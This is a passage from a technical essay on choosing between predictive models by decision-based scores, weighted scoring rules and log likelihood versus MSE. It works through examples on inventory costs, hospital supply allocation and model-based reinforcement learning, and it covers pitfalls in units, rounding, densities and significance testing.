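because $a_p$ is by definition the action with the lowest expected loss under $p$. No model can lead to cheaper decisions on average than the true distribution does. *Properization* (2018) uses the same construction to repair improper scoring rules, by treating the announced distribution as the action.

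A decision score is usually not strictly proper, since different distributions can lead to the same action. That doesn't matter if the model has only one use, because two models that always lead to the same actions are equally good for that use.

Conversely, *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that, for a finite set of possible outcomes, every proper scoring rule comes from some decision problem. Someone who compares models by log likelihood is in effect choosing them for the betting problem described earlier, which may be very different from the user's problem.

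### A stocking problem

Suppose a shop's daily demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Each missing unit costs the shop $9 and each surplus unit costs $1. Ordering one more unit saves $9 if demand exceeds the order and wastes $1 if it does not. At the best order $a$, the expected saving equals the expected waste, so $9\,(1-F(a)) = F(a)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of demand. This gives $F(a)=0.9$, so the shop should order the 90% quantile, which is 125.6.

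For any order $a$, let $z=(a-100)/20$, and let $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ be the standard normal density and cumulative probability. The expected cost is

$$20\,\big[10\,\varphi(z) + 10\,z\,\Phi(z) - 9z\big].$$

This cost is $35.1 at the best order and $79.8 when ordering the mean, 100. Squared error rewards accurate means, but even a perfectly accurate mean is the wrong quantity to order here.

The table compares the true distribution with five predictions. In each case the shop orders the prediction's own 90% quantile.

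| Prediction | Order | Expected MSE | Expected NLL | Expected cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(100, 20²), the truth | 125.6 | 400 | 4.41 | 35.1 |
| N(100, 5²) | 106.4 | 400 | 10.53 | 58.2 |
| N(105, 20²) | 130.6 | 425 | 4.45 | 36.1 |
| N(91, 20²) | 116.6 | 481 | 4.52 | 39.4 |
| N(110, 20²) | 135.6 | 500 | 4.54 | 38.6 |
| N(119, 5²) | 125.4 | 761 | 17.75 | 35.1 |

N(100, 5²) has a better MSE than N(105, 20²), but it costs the shop $22 a day more because its spread is too small, so the shop orders too little to cover a busy day. N(105, 20²) has the better log likelihood, which is the correct ranking here. Refitting the variance would also solve the problem by turning N(100, 5²) into the true distribution.

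In the next pair, N(91, 20²) scores better than N(110, 20²) on both MSE and NLL, but it costs the shop more. The two predictions have the same spread, so their ranking on both measures depends only on how far each mean is from 100, which is 9 for the first and 10 for the second. The shop's costs also depend on the direction of the error. Ordering 9 units too few adds $4.3 to the expected cost, while ordering 10 too many adds only $3.5.

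N(119, 5²) describes demand poorly and has by far the worst MSE and NLL in the table. But its 90% quantile is almost exactly right, so the shop does as well with this prediction as with the true distribution.

To make this comparison on real data, the shop needs records of demand, including sales it lost by running out. If it orders 125.6 units, its cost for the day is $129.60 when customers want 140 units and $25.60 when they want 100.

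### Sharing out hospital supplies

Decision scores can change the ranking of real forecasts too. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) imagined an official dividing a fixed supply of medical resources among US states before knowing how many Covid-19 patients each would admit. The best division under a given forecast gives every state the same predicted chance of running short. They scored each forecast by the unmet need that would result from following it, minus the unmet need that would remain even with perfect foresight.

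This decision depends on relative need. Suppose one forecast predicts exponentially distributed needs with means of 1 and 4 in two places, and another predicts means of 2 and 8. Both forecasts lead to four-fifths of the supplies going to the second place, so they get the same score, even though one predicts twice as much illness as the other.

Gerding and colleagues compared this score with the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS for forecasts given as quantiles. The table below shows results for three of the ten models that forecast admissions on 3 January 2022, with 15,000 units to share out. Lower is better in both columns.

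| Model | Avoidable unmet need | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 |

CU-select's predictions were generally too low, but it led to the best allocation of all ten models because it captured the differences between states better. Over 13 weeks the two rankings were more alike, with the same four models at the top and the same five at the bottom. Unlike the interval score, the decision score also applies to allocations made without a forecast, such as dividing supplies by population. Only one of the nine models, an ensemble, beat that method.

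The allocation problem was hypothetical. The forecasters had supplied only 23 quantiles per prediction, so Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each distribution. They note that scoring forecasts this way afterwards is not strictly fair, since forecasters who had known the rule might have submitted different forecasts. They also excluded supplies such as vaccines, which change the number of people who fall ill. The proof that a decision score is proper assumes that the action does not affect the outcome.

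### Scores for thresholds and tails

Sometimes users can't write down their costs but know which outcomes matter most, such as winds strong enough to close a bridge. Scoring the models only on days when such winds occurred rewards a model that always predicts strong winds.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. One forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast it correctly. An "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5.

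| Forecaster | MSE, all outcomes | MSE, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Multiplying the log score by a weight that is larger for extreme outcomes has the same fault, and *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) notes that the weighted score is not proper. Suppose the shop scored its predictions only on days when demand exceeded 130, which is 6.7% of days. A forecaster who moved all the probability above 130 would multiply the density there by 15 and gain 2.7 nats on every scored day.

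*Weighted scoring rules* avoid this by also checking how much probability the model gives to the outcomes of interest. The *censored likelihood score* for outcomes above a threshold $t$ is

$$S(q,y) = \begin{cases} -\log q(y) & \text{if } y \ge t,\\ -\log Q(t) & \text{if } y < t,\end{cases}$$

where $Q(t)$ is the predicted probability of an outcome below $t$. Moving all the probability above the threshold now leads to an infinite penalty on the first ordinary day. The related *conditional likelihood score* grades only the shape of the distribution above $t$. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) explains that it therefore ignores the predicted chance of exceeding $t$, which is often what the user most wants to know.

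The CRPS has a weighted version as well:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\, w(z)\,dz.$$

For each $z$, the squared term is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most $z$, and the weight $w(z)$ controls how much that event counts. Someone who cares only about values above $t$ can set $w$ to 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

With a weight like that, neither the weighted CRPS nor the censored likelihood depends on the shape of the prediction below the threshold, so a model can describe ordinary outcomes badly without penalty. Wessel and colleagues therefore add an unweighted score when they train models. A fixed threshold also doesn't guarantee good predictions far above it. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) warns that two models whose tails decay at different rates may get similar scores,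 and uses a threshold that rises with the sample size.

It is unclear whether weighting helps much in choosing between two wrong models. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* cites simulations that found no systematic improvement. Lerch and colleagues argue that the ordinary log score may be better for testing whether two forecasts perform equally well. They base this on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about which statistical tests are most powerful.

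A weighted score also cannot replace known costs. In the stocking problem, N(91, 20²) still has a better (lower) censored likelihood score above 130 than N(110, 20²), at 0.481 nats against 0.497, although it costs the shop more. The weight emphasises busy days but does not reflect that a missing unit costs nine times as much as a surplus one.

### Learning the weights from past decisions

Sometimes an analyst has records of how past decisions turned out but no simple formula for the costs, or the decision procedure takes too long to run for every candidate model. In *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) train a small neural network to estimate the result of a decision using only the prediction and the outcome.

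The network applies the same increasing function $\nu$ to the outcome and to samples from the predictive distribution. It then calculates the CRPS of the transformed values and rescales the result to match the recorded costs or profits. This is equivalent to a weighted CRPS with $w(z)=\nu'(z)$, so training the network means learning which outcomes matter. Shahroudi and colleagues prove that the score stays strictly proper if $\nu$ is continuous and one-to-one and the rescaling is linear with a positive slope.

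They first tested the method on artificial decision scores generated with four known weightings. The network recovered the weightings almost perfectly, but the test was favourable because the artificial scores came from the same family that the network can represent.

The more realistic test involved a seafood distributor who decides each month how much tuna to buy. Shahroudi and colleagues used real demand and price data and predicted demand by exponential smoothing. They trained the network on 120 months and tested it on another 24. They measured agreement with the distributor's results by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

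| Test data | Tau for the ordinary CRPS | Tau for the learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Subset 1 | −0.22 | 0.70 |
| Subset 2 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Shahroudi and colleagues describe the average improvement as 58%, but it is a rise of 0.58 in the coefficient. The learned score clearly tracks the results better than the CRPS does. However, all the predictions came from one forecasting method, and tau compares rankings of months, so the experiment shows that the learned score can separate good months from bad ones, but not that it would select the best of several models. The printed description also sets the purchase cost at 2.5 times the selling price, which would make it best to buy no tuna, so it is unclear what costs the experiment used.

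Shahroudi and colleagues acknowledge that the learned score may fail on new data if the training months are unrepresentative. They also suggest giving the network information such as the price, which affects profit but was not among its inputs. Even with unlimited data, the method cannot reproduce some costs exactly, including the shop's. Any prediction with the right 90% quantile gives the shop the same expected cost as the true distribution, but a weighted CRPS with positive weights everywhere is strictly proper, so it gives the true distribution a better expected score than any other prediction. When costs are as simple as the shop's, calculating them directly is easier and more accurate.

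### Planning with a learned model

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a *dynamics model*, which predicts how its surroundings will change after each action. A planner then simulates many sequences of actions in the model and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. Developers often train the dynamics model to maximise the log likelihood of the next state, hoping that better predictions will lead to better plans.

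Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model's log likelihood can be only weakly related to the reward earned by planning with it, a problem they called objective mismatch. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart, and 2,400 of half cheetah, a simulated running robot. They then calculated the correlation between the models' log likelihoods and rewards for each of three sets of evaluation data.

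| Data used for the log likelihood | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by an expert controller | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs collected while learning the task | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| States from across the whole range | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Log likelihood averages over the data the analyst supplies, while the reward depends on the states the planner visits and the choices it makes there. This explanation fits the cartpole results well, since the correlation vanishes when the data include many states a good controller never reaches. It fits the half cheetah results less well, because expert runs gave the lowest correlation. Lambert and colleagues connect that result with early trials in which the robot got into a position it could not recover from.

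They also searched for a model with a good likelihood but a bad reward. They changed only the last layer of a cartpole network, about 1% of its parameters, and cut the reward from 176 to 98 while slightly improving the log likelihood. The search doesn't show how often this happens by accident, but it does show that a model with a good likelihood can still lead to a bad reward.

None of this is a reason to prefer MSE. In the same study, cartpole networks trained on MSE never reached full performance, and those trained on log likelihood earned higher rewards before they overfitted.

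Better evaluation data can strengthen the correlation. For half cheetah, it rose from 0.54 to 0.63 when Lambert and colleagues calculated log likelihood on unbroken stretches of a run instead of equally large random batches. Giving more weight in training to states near an expert's path improved cartpole performance when data were scarce, but this method requires knowing a good path in advance.

There is a theoretical reason to train on likelihood, which Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) review in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the model's average KL divergence from the true dynamics is at most $\varepsilon$, no single reward exceeds $R$ in size, and each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. For a controller that behaves like the one that collected the data, the predicted total reward is wrong by at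 most

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

This guarantee is very weak in practice. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a divergence of 0.001 nats, it bounds the error at $443R$, although the total reward cannot exceed $100R$. Lowering the bound to $10R$ would require a divergence of about 0.0000005 nats. The bound also grows as the controller departs from the one that collected the data, which happens when a planner finds a better controller.

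Wei and colleagues surveyed 46 papers that propose solutions and sorted the methods into four groups. One group corrects for differences between the training data and the situations the planner encounters, and another treats model fitting and planning as a single problem of probabilistic inference. The largest group trains the model to predict the value of each situation correctly, even if it gets irrelevant details wrong. The last group builds the planner into the training process, so the model learns directly from the reward.

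Recent studies have found the same problem in *latent world models*, which compress camera images into a list of numbers and predict how those numbers will change. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) measures squared error on the next state instead of log likelihood. On a block-pushing task, one extra pass through the training data cut the error by 32% and raised the planning success rate from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more passes cut the error by another 11%, but the success rate hardly changed. Across the 15 versions of the model saved after these passes, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. On a navigation task, a 93% reduction in error brought no detectable improvement.

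Cheung and He say that a single evaluation in their study can't detect differences smaller than 4 to 7 percentage points, so they could have missed modest gains. The early improvement also suggests that prediction error is useful for rejecting a bad model, even if it can't rank good ones. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), however, choosing among three world models by next-step error would have selected the worst one for reaching distant goals. The models also differed in how much of the past they used, which may explain the result. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) reports that improvements in planning followed a decision-based measure more closely than they followed prediction error. It recommends calculating that measure on a fixed set of candidate plans that have been carried out.

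### The drawbacks of a task-specific measure

A model chosen for one decision may be bad for another. If the shop compared only costs, it would choose N(119, 5²) over N(105, 20²) and save about $1 a day. Suppose it then starts selling a product with the same demand that spoils quickly, so that a surplus unit and a missing unit each cost $1. The best order is now the median, and the expected cost is $22.7 with N(119, 5²) and $16.5 with N(105, 20²). N(105, 20²) had the better log likelihood from the start, which is why log likelihood is a sensible default when future uses are unknown.

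If the costs are only roughly known, an analyst can average the decision score over a plausible range of them. Gerding and colleagues do this for different amounts of medical supplies. They also explain that the CRPS is the average stocking cost when a missing unit costs $2\tau$, a surplus unit costs $2(1-\tau)$, and every $\tau$ between 0 and 1 counts equally. A shop that expects a missing unit to cost between five and fifteen times as much as a surplus one would do better to average over that range alone.

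Averaging doesn't help when users have very different problems. Gerding and colleagues accept that there may be no single score that suits everyone who reads a public forecast, and that some uses, such as helping officials decide how to keep the public informed about an outbreak, may be almost impossible to express as a loss. They suggest that public forecasting projects add decision scores to the general ones they already report.

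Testing each model in the full decision can also be expensive, particularly if it involves a robot. One compromise is to use log likelihood to discard the clearly bad models and test only the rest in the full decision. Keeping only the top one or two would be risky, given the weak correlations that Lambert and colleagues found.

Realised costs can also be noisy, because a few expensive days strongly affect the average. If the days are independent, the shop needs about 50 of them before the difference in cost between N(100, 5²) and N(105, 20²) is twice its standard error. For N(91, 20²) and N(110, 20²), it would need about 17,000 days, but those two predictions differ in cost by only 2%, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

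## How can the comparison itself go wrong?

An analyst can choose the right measure and still pick the wrong model, because two scores are comparable only if they refer to the same target, in the same units and on the same cases. Log likelihood needs more care than MSE because it depends on a density, which changes with the units and which some models don't supply.

### Units and transformed targets

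Multiplying every target and prediction by a positive constant $c$ multiplies every error by $c$ and the MSE by $c^2$. It also spreads the same probability over a range $c$ times as wide, which divides every density by $c$ and lowers the log likelihood by $\log c$ for each observation. For example, if a model predicts the height of a river with an RMSE of 0.2 metres and a Gaussian with that standard deviation, switching to centimetres raises the MSE from 0.04 to 400 and lowers the log likelihood by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ per observation, though the predictions are the same.

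| | Metres | Centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.04 | 400 |
| Predictive log likelihood | 0.19 | −4.41 |

The log likelihoods differ by log 100, or 4.61 nats. A change of units doesn't affect which model is ahead, so mistakes happen when the figures come from different sources. Many programs divide the targets by their standard deviation before training, and some papers report log likelihood on that scale. If the standard deviation is 20, forgetting to convert back makes a model's log likelihood 3.0 nats too high. In the UCI results described earlier, Stirn and colleagues scaled the targets to unit variance, while Seitzer and colleagues reported errors for concrete strength in its original units, so a reader can't compare the two papers' figures.

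Averaging MSE over several datasets causes a similar problem, because the datasets with the largest errors dominate the average. Besides averaging ranks, Landsgesell and colleagues standardise the scores within each dataset by subtracting the models' mean score and dividing by their standard deviation. The two methods order the models almost identically, with an average correlation of about 0.97.

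Transforming the target is harder to handle than rescaling it. Suppose a model predicts a density $q_Z$ for the logarithm of a price. Its density for the price itself is $q_Z(\log y)/y$, so

$$\log q_Y(y) = \log q_Z(\log y) - \log y.$$

The original model had a predictive log likelihood of −5.23 on the three houses in the first section, which sold for 310, 420 and 700 thousand dollars. Suppose a second model predicts a Gaussian for each house's log price, centred on the logs of 300, 450 and 600, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

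| | Predictive log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Original model | −5.23 |
| Rival, scored on log prices | +0.89 |
| Average correction, −log *y* | −6.11 |
| Rival, scored on prices | −5.22 |

The rival seems to win by 6.1 nats without the correction, but the two models are practically tied once it is added. The correction depends only on the outcomes, so it cancels when both models predict log prices. For any other smooth, increasing transformation $g$, the term to add is $\log g'(y)$.

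The rival's MSE can also be miscalculated, because exponentiating the mean of the log price does not give the mean price. If a repair is equally likely to cost $100 or $10,000, exponentiating the mean of the log cost gives $1,000, but the mean cost is $5,050. For a Gaussian on the log scale, the formula given earlier, $e^{a+s^2/2}$, gives the mean. For the rival's predictions, this is only 0.5% above the exponentiated value. For other distributions, the analyst can exponentiate many draws and average the results.

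### Rounded targets

Log likelihood assumes that the outcome can take any value in a range. Real records often repeat values because people round them. A model can then increase its log likelihood without limit by placing very narrow spikes of probability density on the repeated values.

Suppose 5% of the houses in some group sell for exactly $500,000, and a model predicts the same Gaussian for every house in the group, with a mean of $500,000 and a standard deviation of $100,000. Moving 1% of the probability into a spike at $500,000 with a standard deviation of a tenth of a cent raises the log density at that price by 13.8 nats and lowers it elsewhere by 0.01. The average log density over the group rises by 0.68 nats, and each further tenfold narrowing of the spike adds another 0.12. The MSE doesn't change, because the predicted mean is still $500,000.

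This problem came up in a contest held in 2004 and 2005. Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge*, explain that the organisers wanted to test whether learning algorithms could make good probabilistic predictions, and graded both point predictions and whole distributions. Deshpande and colleagues cite two papers from the contest for the finding that concentrating probability into tiny intervals can make the log likelihood of discrete data arbitrarily large. Hue and Boullé (2007), in *A New Probabilistic Approach in Rank Regression with Optimal Bayesian Partitioning*, write that the log score encourages "dishonest predictions" of this kind. "Dishonest" seems a little harsh, since a value that keeps recurring does deserve extra probability. The fault is that the reward depends on how narrow the interval is, which makes no difference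 to anyone who uses the forecast.

The remedy is to score the probability of the interval that rounds to the recorded value. If the records are rounded to the nearest $h$, the score is

$$\log\big[F(y+\tfrac h2) - F(y-\tfrac h2)\big],$$

where $F$ is the predicted cumulative distribution. A probability can't exceed 1, so this score can't exceed zero. In the following example, a wine's rating is 5 with probability 40% and 6 with probability 60%.

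| Prediction | Expected squared error | Expected log density | Expected log probability of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian, mean 5.6, standard deviation 0.49 | 0.24 | −0.71 | −0.72 |
| Correct spikes at 5 and 6, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.71 | −0.67 |
| The same, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.24 | 3.01 | −0.67 |
| The same, standard deviation 0.001 | 0.24 | 5.32 | −0.67 |

The interval score does not depend on the width of the spikes, and it gives them only a small advantage over the Gaussian, because they describe the ratings slightly better. When the rounding is fine compared with the predicted spread, the log probability of the interval is close to the log density plus $\log h$, so the two scores rank models the same way. Rounding prices to the nearest dollar therefore causes no problem unless some model predicts spikes.

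Hue and Boullé propose a variant for cases where the rounding is unknown. They sort the training targets, draw a boundary halfway between each pair of neighbours, and score the predicted probability of the interval containing the outcome. With $N$ training cases, the penalty can't fall below $-\log N$, and a prediction that gives every interval the same probability scores zero. The score depends on the training set, but in their simulation it hardly changed beyond about 100 training cases.

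Removing affected datasets is another option, though a simple filter may miss some. Landsgesell and colleagues exclude targets with fewer than four distinct values, which removed two datasets from ScoringBench but left in the wine quality ratings. Izbicki and Rodrigues found that repeated values can affect density scores other than log likelihood. On a dataset of Black Friday purchases, a simple network that predicts bins beat TabPFN even with 20,000 training cases, apparently because it followed the repeated values more closely.

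### Densities from bins, quantiles and samples

Many current models return bins, quantiles or random draws instead of a density. The analyst has to construct a density from this output before calculating log likelihood, and the construction method can change how the models rank.

Binned predictions are the easiest to turn into a density. Landsgesell and colleagues divide each bin's probability by its width, which gives a density with flat steps, and score models on that. Izbicki and Rodrigues instead place that value at the centre of the bin and interpolate between 200 equally spaced points that cover the training targets and a small margin. This grid can be too coarse if a few targets are extreme. If house prices range from almost nothing to $20 million, the points are about $111,000 apart, and a prediction with a standard deviation of $30,000 becomes 1.5 to 2.4 times as wide as it should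 be. Frank and Bouckaert (2009) avoid steps by weighting the training targets by the predicted bin probabilities and fitting a density, such as a normal, to the weighted values.

For quantiles $q_k$ at probability levels $\alpha_k$, the usual density between two neighbours is

$$\frac{\alpha_{k+1}-\alpha_k}{q_{k+1}-q_k}.$$

Small errors in the quantiles can cause large errors in this ratio. Izbicki and Rodrigues take 199 quantiles from TabICL, at steps of 0.005. If the true distribution is Gaussian with a standard deviation of $30,000, neighbouring quantiles near the middle are $376 apart. Suppose the predicted gaps are alternately 50% too narrow and 50% too wide, so that the quantiles are off by less than $200. The density is then twice the true value in the narrow gaps and two-thirds of it in the wide ones, which lowers the log likelihood by 0.13 nats on average. The effect on the CRPS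 is negligible. Such roughness may explain the gap between TabICL's CRPS and log likelihood ranks described earlier. If two quantiles coincide, the ratio is infinite. Landsgesell and colleagues deal with this by interpolating the cumulative distribution and dividing it into bins of equal width, which smooths the density.

Quantiles also give no information about the tails. About 1% of outcomes should fall outside the outermost of TabICL's 199 quantiles, and a density of zero there would make the NLL infinite. In a 2006 forecasting competition described by Hue and Boullé, the convention was to assume a uniform density between neighbouring values and exponential tails beyond the last ones. Any such convention is a guess, and it affects how the most surprising outcomes are scored.

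A common way to estimate a density from random draws is to place a small Gaussian on each draw and average them. The Gaussians' width, called the bandwidth, matters most where draws are scarce. Suppose a model's true predictive distribution is standard normal, the outcome is 3.5, and the nearest of 100 draws is 2.5. The correct log density is −7.0, but a bandwidth of 0.3 gives about −9.9, and 0.1 gives about −53. Fitting one Gaussian to all the draws, as in the diffusion results discussed earlier, is more stable but discards any skew or separate peaks.

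Bayesian models usually have a formula for the density under each setting of their parameters, so the analyst can average that density over random settings, but even this can fail badly. In *Understanding the Difficulties of Posterior Predictive Estimation*, Agrawal and Domke (2025) found estimates that were sometimes off by hundreds of nats even with a million samples. A few rare settings can account for nearly all of the average, and a finite sample often misses them. The estimated log likelihood then tends to be too low, which gives an unfair advantage to a model scored with more samples.

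A sensible precaution is to choose one method of converting quantiles or draws to densities for all the models before seeing the scores, then repeat the comparison with another bandwidth or grid. If the models' ranking changes, it reflects the conversion more than the models. The CRPS is a useful check because it can be calculated directly from quantiles or draws.

### Scoring an ensemble

An ensemble raises a similar question, because there are several ways to turn its members' predictions into one score. Suppose one network predicts that a house will sell for $430,000 and another predicts $470,000, each with a Gaussian standard deviation of $10,000, and the house sells for $430,000.

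| Method | Log density (prices in thousands) |
|---|---|
| Log of the averaged density | −3.91 |
| One Gaussian with the ensemble's mean and variance | −4.43 |
| Average of the two log densities | −7.22 |

The log of the averaged density is the score of the pooled prediction, which gives each of the two members' distributions half the weight. With $M$ equally weighted members, this score is never more than $\log M$ below the best member's score, or 0.69 nats for two members. The average of the logs is the expected score from picking one member at random, and one bad member can make it very low. The middle row is the score of a different prediction, with a single peak at $450,000.

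MSE has the same ambiguity. The members' squared errors average 800, while the squared error of their average prediction is 400. The difference is always the variance of the members' means. With either measure, the right score is that of the prediction users will receive. A paper that reports the pooled score for its own ensemble and the average of the logs for a competitor's has not compared the two methods fairly.

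### Could the difference be chance?

Deshpande and colleagues call one model better only if the two models' approximate 95% intervals, described in the first section, don't overlap. This rule is cautious, but that matters little for their comparisons because they use at least 10,000 test cases. On smaller test sets, the rule can miss real differences.

Two models' scores on the same cases tend to rise and fall together, since an unusual house is hard for both to predict. Subtracting one score from the other on each case removes most of this shared variation. Let $d_i = \log q_A(y_i) - \log q_B(y_i)$. The estimated gap between the models is the average of the $d_i$, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt n$.

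To see how much pairing helps, suppose many houses have the same true price distribution as house 2 in the first section. Model A predicts this distribution exactly. Model B has the right spread but a mean $10,000 too high, so its expected log likelihood is 0.056 nats lower than A's. The individual log densities have standard deviations of 0.71 for A and 0.78 for B, with a correlation of 0.9, but the differences $d_i$ have a standard deviation of only 0.33.

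| Test | Gap needed with 400 cases | Cases needed for a gap of 0.056 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals must not overlap | 0.149 | 2,870 |
| Twice the standard error, ignoring the correlation | 0.105 | 1,440 |
| Twice the standard error of the paired differences | 0.033 | 144 |

With 400 cases, the paired analysis would typically find a gap of 0.056 ± 0.033, while the separate intervals would overlap heavily. The last column gives the number of cases at which the expected gap just reaches the threshold, so a test set of that size would detect the gap only about half the time. MSE would need the same 144 cases, because the two models have equal spreads and the difference in their squared errors is therefore proportional to the difference in their log densities.

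Izbicki and Rodrigues use the calculation in the middle row and acknowledge that ignoring the correlation makes it conservative. They also correct for testing many pairs of methods, which is important in a large benchmark. If the two models in each of 20 pairs are equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level will still produce one "significant" difference on average.

Other mistakes make the standard error too small. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, which is rarely true of houses on the same street or temperatures on consecutive days. In cross-validation, the scores from different parts of one dataset are also related. Landsgesell and colleagues therefore average each dataset's five scores before the statistical test, which gives them 101 observations from 101 datasets rather than 505. Comparing two trained networks gives only weak evidence about the methods that produced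 them unless the analyst repeats the training with different random seeds.

Even in a paired comparison, a few cases can dominate the average. Suppose model B beats model A by 0.05 nats on 999 cases and loses by 80 nats on one. A leads by 0.03 nats on average, with a standard error of 0.08, so the result is inconclusive. But if such cases occur once in a thousand, a test set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. B would then appear to win with almost no uncertainty. MSE can mislead in the same way, as in the earlier example of repair costs.

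### What to do when the measures disagree

Suppose model A has an MSE of 0.90 and a log likelihood of −1.55, while model B has an MSE of 1.00 and a log likelihood of −1.40. The analyst first confirms that both scores use the same cases, units and method of calculating densities, then refits the variance, because a wrong overall spread can lower the log likelihood by more than better means raise it.

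For Gaussian predictions, the best single factor for the predicted variances is the average squared error on validation data, measured in units of the predicted variance:

$$k^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(y_i-m_i)^2}{s_i^2}.$$

If $k^2$ is 2.25 for model A, its standard deviations need to be 1.5 times as large. The refit raises its log likelihood by $\tfrac12(k^2-1)-\log k$, or 0.22 nats, to about −1.33. If B's factor is close to 1, its score stays at −1.40 and A now leads on both measures. The analyst should confirm this on test data not used in the refit, and must then deploy the refitted version of A, because the original still has the wrong spread.

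If the two measures still disagree, the paired differences can help show where the disagreement comes from. Sorting them shows whether a few cases decide the result. Those cases may contain errors, or they may be valid but unusual, in which case a larger test set is needed. Plotting the differences against the predicted spread shows whether one model gains by predicting a smaller spread for easier cases, which is a real improvement that MSE can't detect.

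Calibration checks then show whether the winning model's probabilities are usable. One check uses the probability that the model gave to values at or below each outcome, as Izbicki and Rodrigues did. A histogram of these probabilities should be roughly flat. Peaks at both ends mean the predictions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are too high or too low overall. Interval coverage is simpler to check, but it is also subject to chance. With 400 independent cases, a calibrated model's 90% intervals will usually contain between 87% and 93% of the outcomes.

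Good overall coverage can also hide errors that cancel. If 90% intervals contain 99% of outcomes for cheap houses and 81% for expensive ones, and the two groups are the same size, overall coverage is exactly 90%. Checking each group separately would reveal the errors. Sluijterman and colleagues add that coverage, like log likelihood, cannot separate the noise from the model's own uncertainty.

These checks can correct a faulty comparison, but the analyst should not use them to choose the measure after seeing which model wins. The analyst should apply the measure chosen beforehand to the corrected models, on test data that the checks have not used. If the paired interval for the difference includes zero, the test hasn't established which model is better, and the analyst can reasonably choose the one that costs less to run unless a larger test is worth the expense.
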